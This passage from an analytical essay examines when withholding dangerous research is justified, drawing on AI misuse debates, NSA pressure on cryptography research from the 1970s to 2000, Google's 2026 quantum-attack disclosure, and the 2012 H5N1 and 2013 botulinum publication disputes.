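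One response is that AI can help detect AI-generated content. Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties. Attackers can train a system against the detector until it evades detection. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that passed their detector's filter were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many new examples. A detector may also be impractical to use. To catch imitated voices, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real speakers.

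The case for withholding AI research can also be stronger when defenders are more likely than attackers to already have the knowledge, or could more easily discover it themselves. On social media, the defender may be a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could make the relevant discovery itself. Many of the people who would misuse the technology couldn't, so publication gives attackers more new information than it gives the defender.

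Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. They support this with reasoning and examples but do not measure the fraction. Their argument is weaker for models that are dangerous mainly because they find flaws in software. Defenders can use such a model to find and patch those flaws first, so the lessons of computer security may still apply.

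### Whether withholding works, and at what cost

The classic argument for distrusting secrecy comes from the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything but the key. Many people have to know how an army's cipher works, and the enemy may capture the equipment. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing the whole system is slow and expensive. Cryptographers call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle, and critics of secrecy often extend it to a general rule against "security through obscurity".

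Extending Kerckhoffs's principle this way goes too far. Kerckhoffs was advising people who could design a system to survive exposure. His principle suits software quite well, since a program that is safe only because nobody has noticed its flaw needs repair. But a method for making a virus more contagious has no key to change after a leak, so secrecy may be the only protection available. The principle is still a reason to think that this protection may not last.

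The people who decide whether secrecy is needed may also have an interest in it. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders gain status and power from access to secrets and so readily see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought openness would make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime. Bostrom does not go that far, but he agrees that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical. He also says that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers. Each justified exception to telling the truth may also weaken the habit and make the next exception easier.

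Shevlane and Dafoe's framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, including economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. These benefits may make a publication worthwhile even if it does some harm to security. Researchers also have options between full publication and silence. They can prepare defensive tools and publish those first, or share some results only with other scientists. Bostrom mentions the less obvious option of putting less effort into discovering the dangerous information.

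### An illustration of how long secrecy pays

A simple calculation can show how the premises depend on one another. Suppose that publication would let attackers do harm worth h per year, that withholding costs d per year, and that others find the result at a constant rate r. After t years, the probability that nobody else has found it is e^(−rt), so secrecy is still preventing an expected harm of h × e^(−rt) per year. Withholding pays while this is greater than d, which is until

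t = ln(h/d)/r.

The table uses a harm four times the cost, a ratio chosen only for illustration. Where a source gives p, the share of secrets that others find in a year, r is −ln(1 − p). The last row uses a case from The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, in which a researcher learned that he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw.

| Source of the rate | Speed of rediscovery | Withholding pays for about |
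|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.76% a year | 23 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 13.5% a year | 10 years |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7%, treated as yearly | 10 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% a year | 6 years |
| Exploit seller quoted by Motherboard | Average life of one year | 17 months |
| Case reported by The Decoder | Ten other finders in six weeks | 6 days |

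How long secrecy is worthwhile depends much more on the speed of rediscovery than on the size of the harm. If the harm were forty times the loss from secrecy instead of four, secrecy would be worthwhile for only about 2.7 times as long. If others found the result ten times as fast, it would be worthwhile for a tenth as long. An organization that defends secrecy by pointing to the severity of the harm therefore also needs to say how soon others are likely to find the same result.

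The calculation assumes that the first rediscovery gives every attacker the secret. But the second finder may be honest or may keep the result for private use, so secrecy can remain useful for longer than the table suggests. Leaks shorten that time. If the secret also leaks at a rate of 0.1 per year, the two rates add and the 23 years in the first row become about nine.

The formula also assumes that the organization cannot tell whether anyone else has found the result and must choose a publication date in advance. If it could tell, it would do better to withhold the result until someone else found it, and then publish.

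Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery is another simplification. In the Chrome data, a second party had reported 6.9 per cent of flaws within a month and 10.2 per cent within a year, so a flaw with no second report in the first month had only about a 3.5 per cent chance of getting one in the next eleven. People may find the easy flaws early and leave the difficult ones, in which case a flaw that nobody else finds in the first few weeks is worth keeping secret for longer. But the rate may also have dropped because flaws were fixed and people then stopped reporting them.

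The answer changes most when defenders can repair the weakness. Publication then does harm only until users have the fix, while permanent secrecy leaves them exposed to whoever finds the flaw next. Suppose the maker needs 45 days to write a fix and all users install it at once. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers can use the flaw for all 45 days, whereas if the finder tells only the maker, attackers must first discover it themselves.

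At 12.7 per cent a year, the flaw would on average stay secret for about 99 per cent of the 45 days. Waiting would prevent nearly all the harm, and its drawbacks would be only a quarter as large as that harm, so it would clearly be worthwhile. With ten other finders in six weeks, and assuming that any of them might be an attacker, the flaw would stay secret for only about 9 per cent of the time. The drawbacks of waiting would then outweigh the harm it prevented. In both cases the reason for secrecy ends when users have the fix, so the ten years in the table shrink to 45 days at most. Users often install fixes late, which can justify withholding technical details somewhat longer. For a pathogen with no vaccine or treatment, there is no fix to end the need for secrecy, so the original formula still applies.

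## Government pressure: cryptography research and the NSA

A government that wants to keep research secret can ban publication, withhold funding, leave researchers unsure what the law allows, or ask them not to publish. From the late 1970s, cryptographers at American universities and companies faced all four. The government delayed or suppressed some work, but it did not stop the open study of ciphers, and by 2000 it had given up most of its own restrictions.

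### The RSA memo of 1977

In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a technical memo about a cipher now called RSA, after their initials. It was the first practical form of public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had proposed the year before. With older ciphers, the sender and recipient must first find a safe way to share a secret key. With a public-key cipher, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a second key private to decrypt them.

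RSA does this with prime numbers. The recipient multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product, n, and another number, e. The sender turns the message into a number m and computes c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The recipient recovers m by computing cᵈ mod n, where d is a private number such that ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who could factor n into p and q could work out d, but nobody knew a practical way to factor numbers of a hundred digits.

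Martin Gardner described the cipher in his *Scientific American* column that August. Asecuritysite's *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023) quotes him telling readers that the memo was "free to anyone who writes Rivest" and encloses a self-addressed envelope. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that about 7,000 people asked for it.

In July J. A. Meyer had written to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published papers on cryptography and had scheduled a symposium at Cornell University for October. He warned that these publications might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that Rivest stopped sending out the memo on the advice of MIT's lawyers. Rivest recalled in ACM's *Oral History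 of Ron Rivest* that the lawyers finally allowed the mailing in December.

This small case fits the definition of a reversal well, because the researchers made a public offer, stopped honouring it with no date for resuming, and then resumed. Meyer's letter triggered the pause, although it had no legal force and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later concluded that he had written it on his own initiative. The letter had an effect because the law was so vague that university lawyers took months to decide whether mailing a mathematical memo was an arms export. The pause protected no secret, since Gardner had already explained the method to the magazine's readers.

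Hellman's group at Stanford faced the same threat and did not stop. The university's lawyer thought publication was legal, but he told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at Cornell. After talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman, a member of the faculty, presented the papers for them. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

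### Secrecy orders and research grants

The government had a much stronger power over inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to order an inventor to keep an invention secret whenever the head of a defence agency thought disclosing it would harm national security. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were in force at any time in the two decades after 1958, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified.

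In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a government order to keep secret the principles of a cipher device he had invented. If he described them to anyone but federal agents, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

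Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA in 1977, called the Davida order a "bureaucratic error" by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He then had a higher-level committee review such requests. That committee disagreed about Nicolai's scrambler, and Inman asked for the order himself because he thought that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". However, according to an internal NSA history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications-security directorate thought the scrambler should be classified, and a senior official noted that it used well-known techniques.

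The law compelled Davida and Nicolai to be silent, so their silence was not a reversal. The NSA did reverse its position, mainly because of publicity. Inman said that press reports had brought Davida's case to his attention, and that the question of a secrecy order would not have arisen if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent. The agency could therefore silence inventors who applied for patents, but it had no comparable power over academics who published their ideas.

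The NSA had more influence over grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded much academic work on ciphers. In April 1977, two NSA officials told Fred Weingarten, who ran one of the NSF's programmes, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten had asked the NSF's lawyers about this two years earlier, and they had found no such directive for research. He agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals but refused secret reviews such as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

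In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman it would not pay for parts of his project. Inman telephoned the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency might classify his results and then cut off his funds if he objected. The NSF approved his grant that December, but required him to report any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version. It thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment.

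### Voluntary review before publication

Inman first tried to persuade the public that a problem existed. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with academics. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that unrestrained public discussion of ciphers could seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its messages. He wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which could classify nuclear research even when private citizens did it. He had a bill drafted, but a declassified NSA history calls it "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was protective of academic freedom.

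That left voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which had eight members from the academic world and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt that they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a trial of prepublication review on these terms:

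- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
- It would reply promptly and explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or accept the result.

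Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He also doubted that the NSA's attempt to control publication was lawful. The Justice Department had advised that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas, because they imposed a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Davida wrote that the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way", by keeping ahead of everyone else. An NSF advisory panel also objected to the scheme in July 1981, calling it "unnecessary" and "unprecedented".

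In practice the NSA asked for very little. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982. The agency thought two had implications for national security, and both authors settled the matter with it. Landau counted 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. On both counts, the agency objected to roughly one paper in twenty. This could mean academic work rarely threatened the agency, but authors with the most sensitive results may not have submitted them. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged its authors to submit papers for review but did not ask whether they had.

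The NSA was dissatisfied with the scheme because it feared a "blockbuster" paper that revealed a radical breakthrough, and it saw a danger in reviewing manuscripts after authors had sent them to journals. Inman recalled that the scheme ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law journal article, also judged it a failure. The scheme had been workable when the field was small; in 1982 cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. An informal arrangement like this is hard to run once thousands of people, many of them abroad, are writing on the subject.

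The scheme faced its most serious test in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, to run quickly in software. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government control of cryptography, and Gilmore posted it on an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

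Xerox chose to withhold the paper at the NSA's request, without being ordered to. The request was probably enough because Xerox depended on government contracts. MIT, by contrast, had resisted a condition attached to a grant. Gilmore's copy came from the kind of parallel review that had worried the agency in 1982. By the time the NSA asked for secrecy, too many people had the paper for it to stay secret.

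### Export controls and the government's own reversal

Export law was the government's most durable means of control. It classed ciphers as munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell encryption abroad. In the early 1990s, companies could easily get licences only for products with short keys. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The usual limit for mass-market software was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. Companies did not want to maintain two versions of every product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption many Americans used.

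In April 1993, the government offered an alternative. It would promote strong encryption for telephones if the authorities could obtain the keys. The White House described this as a "voluntary program" to improve privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement (quoted in USACM, 1994). The device, the Clipper chip, used an NSA cipher called Skipjack whose design was secret. Buyers had to trust that officials would not misuse the keys and that the cipher was sound, and few did.

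Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, then challenged the export rules in court. He had written a program called Snuffle, which turned a hash function into a cipher. People could freely export hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint, but the State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the appeals court agreed in May 1999, but in September the court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

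The government changed its rules before the rehearing, as the last of several steps.

| Date | What the government did | Pressure it relieved |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls, and allowed export of 56-bit products whose makers promised to build in access to keys | Commercial |
| June 1998 | Declassified Skipjack | The military's need for cheap commercial software |
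| September 1998 | Announced that it would drop the promise of key access for 56-bit products | Commercial and technical |
| January 2000 | Allowed export of retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and of publicly available source code after a notice to the government | Commercial and legal |

Commercial pressure is the best explanation for most of this. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that the computer industry, including Microsoft, had "all but shoved" the NSA into the open with its demands to sell strong encryption abroad. The NSA and FBI were then still publicly arguing for limits. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of those limits. Each of the three rule changes also made it easier for companies to sell their products, as they wanted.

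The lawsuit better explains why the government treated source code specially in 2000. That treatment did little for companies that sold finished programs, but it let Bernstein and other researchers publish online. It also gave a higher court much less reason to rule against the government. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the constitutional question, so the threat of losing may have influenced the government more than any judgment did.

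Technical change had weakened the controls by then. Strong encryption programs were circulating on the internet, and programmers outside the United States could write their own. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. This made it hard to call the permitted products secure. But technology alone does not explain the timing, because short keys had been getting easier to break for years.

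The NSA's own interests were changing too. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that the agency came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s because good commercial products helped it protect American communications. Skipjack's release fits this explanation. The Defense Department wanted companies to build the cipher into affordable software, which they could hardly do while the design was secret. Outside cryptographers soon found attacks on slightly shortened versions of Skipjack but none that broke the full cipher. The government had not been hiding a fatal flaw, and it would have avoided much of the suspicion if it had followed Kerckhoffs's principle from the start.

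### What secrecy gained

The strongest evidence that withholding can work comes from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted for unclassified data in 1977. IBM designed it with the NSA's help. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers of this type, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the results that occur more often than they would by chance. Those patterns reveal parts of the key.

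IBM's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, told Biham and Shamir that the team had designed DES to resist the attack and then kept quiet for 18 years for national security reasons. The resistance came largely from the S-boxes, tables that replace one group of bits with another. Coppersmith's paper *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* reports that an attacker would need the encryptions of more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text, which made the method impractical.

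Secrecy therefore gave the NSA about 16 years in which it could use the attack against foreign ciphers whose designers did not know of it. It also left other people exposed. Biham and Shamir later used the method against several ciphers from the 1980s, including versions of Merkle's Khafre, which the designers could have strengthened if IBM had been free to publish.

This secret may have lasted so long because only a few people at IBM and the NSA knew it and hardly anyone else was looking for it. Public-key cryptography stayed secret for a much shorter time. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a cipher very like RSA in 1973, and the MIT group found it independently four years later. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, some 20 years after the method had become public. As far as Rivest knows, GCHQ never used the method.

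Inman mainly feared that foreign governments would adopt the new ciphers. He later said this happened much more slowly than he had expected, because there was almost no demand for strong encryption outside governments. The damage to intelligence was smaller than he had predicted. Hellman added that even people who use good ciphers often make mistakes that let an agency read their messages. Outsiders still cannot check the classified evidence Inman had, but he had little reason to play down a danger on which he had staked his public credibility.

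### What secrecy cost

Hellman had argued in 1977 that businesses and private citizens would need strong encryption as they came to rely on computers. Wallerstein noted that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with computer data. Because good commercial ciphers were one defence against this, he said, too much secrecy in research could harm national security. Inman eventually agreed. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make their ciphers available to protect such information.

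Secrecy also made official standards harder to trust. Johnson (1998) reports in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* that the NSA wanted to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48 and settled with IBM on 56. A 56-bit key is 256 times easier to search for than a 64-bit one. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it. Outsiders could see that the key was short, but they could not know that the unexplained S-boxes made the cipher stronger. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse the design when IBM submitted it. Critics reasonably suspected a hidden weakness, and the government could not reassure them without revealing differential cryptanalysis.

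A later standard raised a similar suspicion. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of recommended curves for elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that needs shorter keys than RSA. These curves now help secure much of the web. Their designers had derived part of each curve by putting a starting number, or seed, through a hash function. This was meant to show that nobody had chosen the curve for a secret flaw. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and someone who knew of a rare weakness could have tried seed after seed until one produced a weak curve.

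Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had generated the seeds, reportedly said that he had made them from a phrase he could no longer remember (Schneier, 2023, *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*). This explanation did not ease suspicion. By then people had better reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had put a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness, into a different standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC.

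In 2023 the cryptographer Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could recover the phrase. Schneier noted that a phrase that produced the seeds would be strong evidence against a deliberate weakness. But outsiders should not have had to search for it. If the NSA had published how it made the seeds along with the standard, people could have checked them from the start.

### Google's partial disclosure in 2026

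Google Quantum AI tried to avoid this kind of distrust when it withheld its own attack. Elliptic-curve ciphers are secure against ordinary computers, but a large enough quantum computer could break them. In March 2026 Google's researchers estimated that this would take fewer resources than most experts had thought. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* put the time at 18 minutes or possibly less and the requirement at 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, while Google's most advanced processor had 105.

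Google published the estimate but not the circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer would run. Instead, it released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the information behind it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google Research said it wanted to avoid leaking sensitive attack details. It was also concerned that alarming claims could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, many of which depend on elliptic curves. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, called this a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem that "has no good precedent".

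Google's proof was less reliable than it appeared. It certified that a program had checked the secret circuits and measured their size, so a bug in that program could let a false claim pass. Within weeks, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of a circuit better than Google's on every measure. The security firm had forged the proof by exploiting flaws in Google's code and had found no such circuit. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims still held.

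Google narrowed its openness without fully reversing it, sharing the warning but withholding the means of attack. It had consulted the US government before publishing, but it is unclear whether officials asked for the secrecy or were only told about it. A comparison with Anthropic suggests that it may have mattered whether the system under attack was in use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas Google's target protects a great deal of money.

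Google's reason for withholding the circuits is weak on the security argument's second premise, that attackers would not soon get the information elsewhere. According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), other researchers had openly matched and then improved on the circuits by early June. Nobody yet had a quantum computer that could run them, so the two months of secrecy probably prevented no thefts. The secrecy also did defenders little harm, because they needed only the estimate to know that they should start replacing their ciphers.

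## New evidence: the bird flu papers and the botulinum sequence

In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers unanimously recommended withholding key details from two papers on bird flu. Three months later they recommended publishing both, one over the objections of six members, and said that new information had changed their assessment. In 2013 a medical journal published two papers on a botulinum toxin without the toxin's gene sequence, which became public after tests showed that an existing treatment worked. New evidence was the stated reason for ending secrecy in both cases. It explains the botulinum release well, but the bird flu decision had several other possible causes.

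### The advice to withhold the bird flu details

H5N1, a bird flu virus, rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died. It did not spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use in place of people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

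White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the health department, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, according to *H5N1* (Susan Ehrlich, 2014). Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member of the board. On 20 December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

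The members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. The board wanted to warn governments that it could, so that they could prepare, but feared that the details would help a person, organization or government make a similar virus. In Bostrom's terms, it accepted an idea hazard in order to give the warning and tried to avoid the data hazard. The members called their advice "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

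The board could only advise, so the health department passed on its recommendation as a request. The department also said the government was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people who legitimately needed them. Meanwhile, the journals delayed publication.

The journals only delayed publication. Printing the redacted versions would have been a reversal, because their settled practice was to publish enough for others to repeat the work. The government came closer to a reversal. Its 1985 directive called for classifying research that had to stay secret, but the government asked for secrecy without classifying either paper.

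On 20 January 2012 the authors and other flu researchers announced that they would suspend certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days to allow time for international discussion. The NSABB had discussed a different kind of moratorium, in which scientists would withhold the results of such work until there was agreement on how to share them. The researchers' pause did not cover results they already had. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* counts 40 researchers behind the moratorium, which lasted about a year.

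The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. The group preferred full publication, once the research had been explained to the public and its safety and security had been reviewed. It called redaction "not viable" for these papers because health officials needed the information urgently and nobody had a way to send it confidentially to laboratories in many countries. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the removed details.

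Redaction also put international cooperation at risk. Both teams had received virus samples through a WHO network. Under an agreement that took effect in May 2011, countries that share their flu viruses should receive some of the benefits. A country that could not read the results of research on its samples would have had less reason to supply more.

### What was new in March

The government reconvened the NSABB on 29 and 30 March because the authors had presented unpublished data in Geneva and then revised their papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some further scientific clarifications. The NSABB (2012) said in its public statement that additional information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation".

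Part of that information concerned how dangerous the viruses were. In January the members had written that one team's virus spread efficiently between mammals and was still highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease). NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that by March the majority no longer thought any of the viruses had both properties. The six dissenters had read the same revised paper but concluded that Fouchier's virus seemed as pathogenic as its natural parent. According to the Geneva meeting's report, neither team had designed its experiment to measure pathogenicity or how readily the virus spread. The clarifications could therefore weaken the earlier fear but not show that the virus was harmless.

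Even the dissenters supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which they thought less dangerous because he had used less virulent strains. But he must have chosen those strains before he wrote the first manuscript, so the choice alone cannot explain why the whole board wanted his details withheld in December but supported publishing them in March.

The board also received unpublished findings about how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in nature. The majority thought the findings made it more useful to know which mutations mattered, because health officials could look for them in birds and people and consider them when preparing vaccines. The dissenters doubted that the benefits would come soon. They thought natural viruses might evolve differently, so searching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible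 virus before it spread. Outsiders could not judge who was right because the new findings were secret.

Another explanation is that the compromise recommended in December had failed. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. Without a way to do this, redaction would have kept the details from health officials as well as from possible attackers. The board wrote in its findings that the need for such a system had "never been more apparent", but presented this as a lesson for future papers, not as a reason to publish these two.

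The board also seems to have applied a different standard. In January the members worried that the details would help someone develop a dangerous virus, without saying how soon. In March the majority asked whether the papers would enable misuse in the near term. A paper could pass the second test and still fail the first, so the change in standard, rather than new data, may explain part of the board's change of position.

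The Geneva meeting triggered the board's reversal, since the government called the members back because of what the authors had presented there. What persuaded the members is less clear. The revised papers probably made the majority less afraid of full publication, while the failure of redaction removed the alternative they had preferred. Berns's account deserves weight because he volunteered a practical reason that the board played down in its official explanation. The members still split 12 to 6, so the new data did not settle the matter even among people who had seen all of it.

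### The dissenters

One of the six, Michael Osterholm, thought the NIH had arranged the meeting to get the result it wanted. In a leaked letter, he wrote that the agenda and speakers gave a "very 'one-sided' picture", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). (Osterholm directed the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) The experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the board's decision would affect them. He called the classified security briefing nearly useless because it ignored the risk that careless scientists would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories. Fouchier had also told the meeting about another unpublished result, which Osterholm expected to raise the same questions. He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, only that officials cared more about getting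 out of a dilemma than about weighing the risks.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, rejected this point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Her staff had sent members the draft agenda a week beforehand and found no comments from Osterholm. She said that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality, and that many had found the security briefing thorough. She also confirmed part of Berns's account, saying that discussions after December had concluded that a system for sharing the details could not be built quickly, if at all.

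Patterson's reply answers the charge of deliberate bias better than the charge of conflicting interests. Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later made the second charge more carefully. The director of the NIH institute that had funded the research took part in the board's debate, and Ehrlich argued that an agency that has thought research important enough to fund has a stake in seeing it published. She wanted an independent presidential commission with its own staff and budget, which would limit a funder's part in discussions of its own projects. She also thought the government should have looked for the danger while planning and reviewing the research, years before there was a manuscript.

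The health secretary and the NIH's director accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues judged that the arguments for and against publication were still largely unresolved. By then the dispute had moved from the papers to the experiments, and the US government had paused funding for some of them in 2014.

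### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government, which had learned of the matter from the American debate. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law for that purpose, so they turned to export controls meant to prevent the spread of weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). In March 2012 the health minister told parliament in a letter that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed a permit (CIDRAP News, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012).

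The European rules exempted fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work was fundamental. Koos van der Bruggen, a researcher who had advised on Dutch biosecurity policy, pointed out that Fouchier had elsewhere described the work's aim as preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison, but he eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence before the end of April.

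Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but in 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling, finding that Erasmus had no case because it already had its licence. It did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen said the common view was that researchers still had to apply, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying. Bernstein's challenge to the American encryption rules had also ended inconclusively, after the government loosened them.

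### The botulinum sequence

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors had antitoxins for all seven recognized types. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type, found in a sample from a sick baby. They called it type H and said none of the available antitoxins neutralized it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but at the researchers' suggestion, the editors agreed to withhold this one until someone had developed an antitoxin (CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*).

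The journal wrongly stated in an editorial that the authors had government approval to publish the papers without the sequence. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the US health department that officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. The California department had also told reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision to withhold the sequence, and later apologized for the error. Arnon had proposed withholding it, and the journal agreed.

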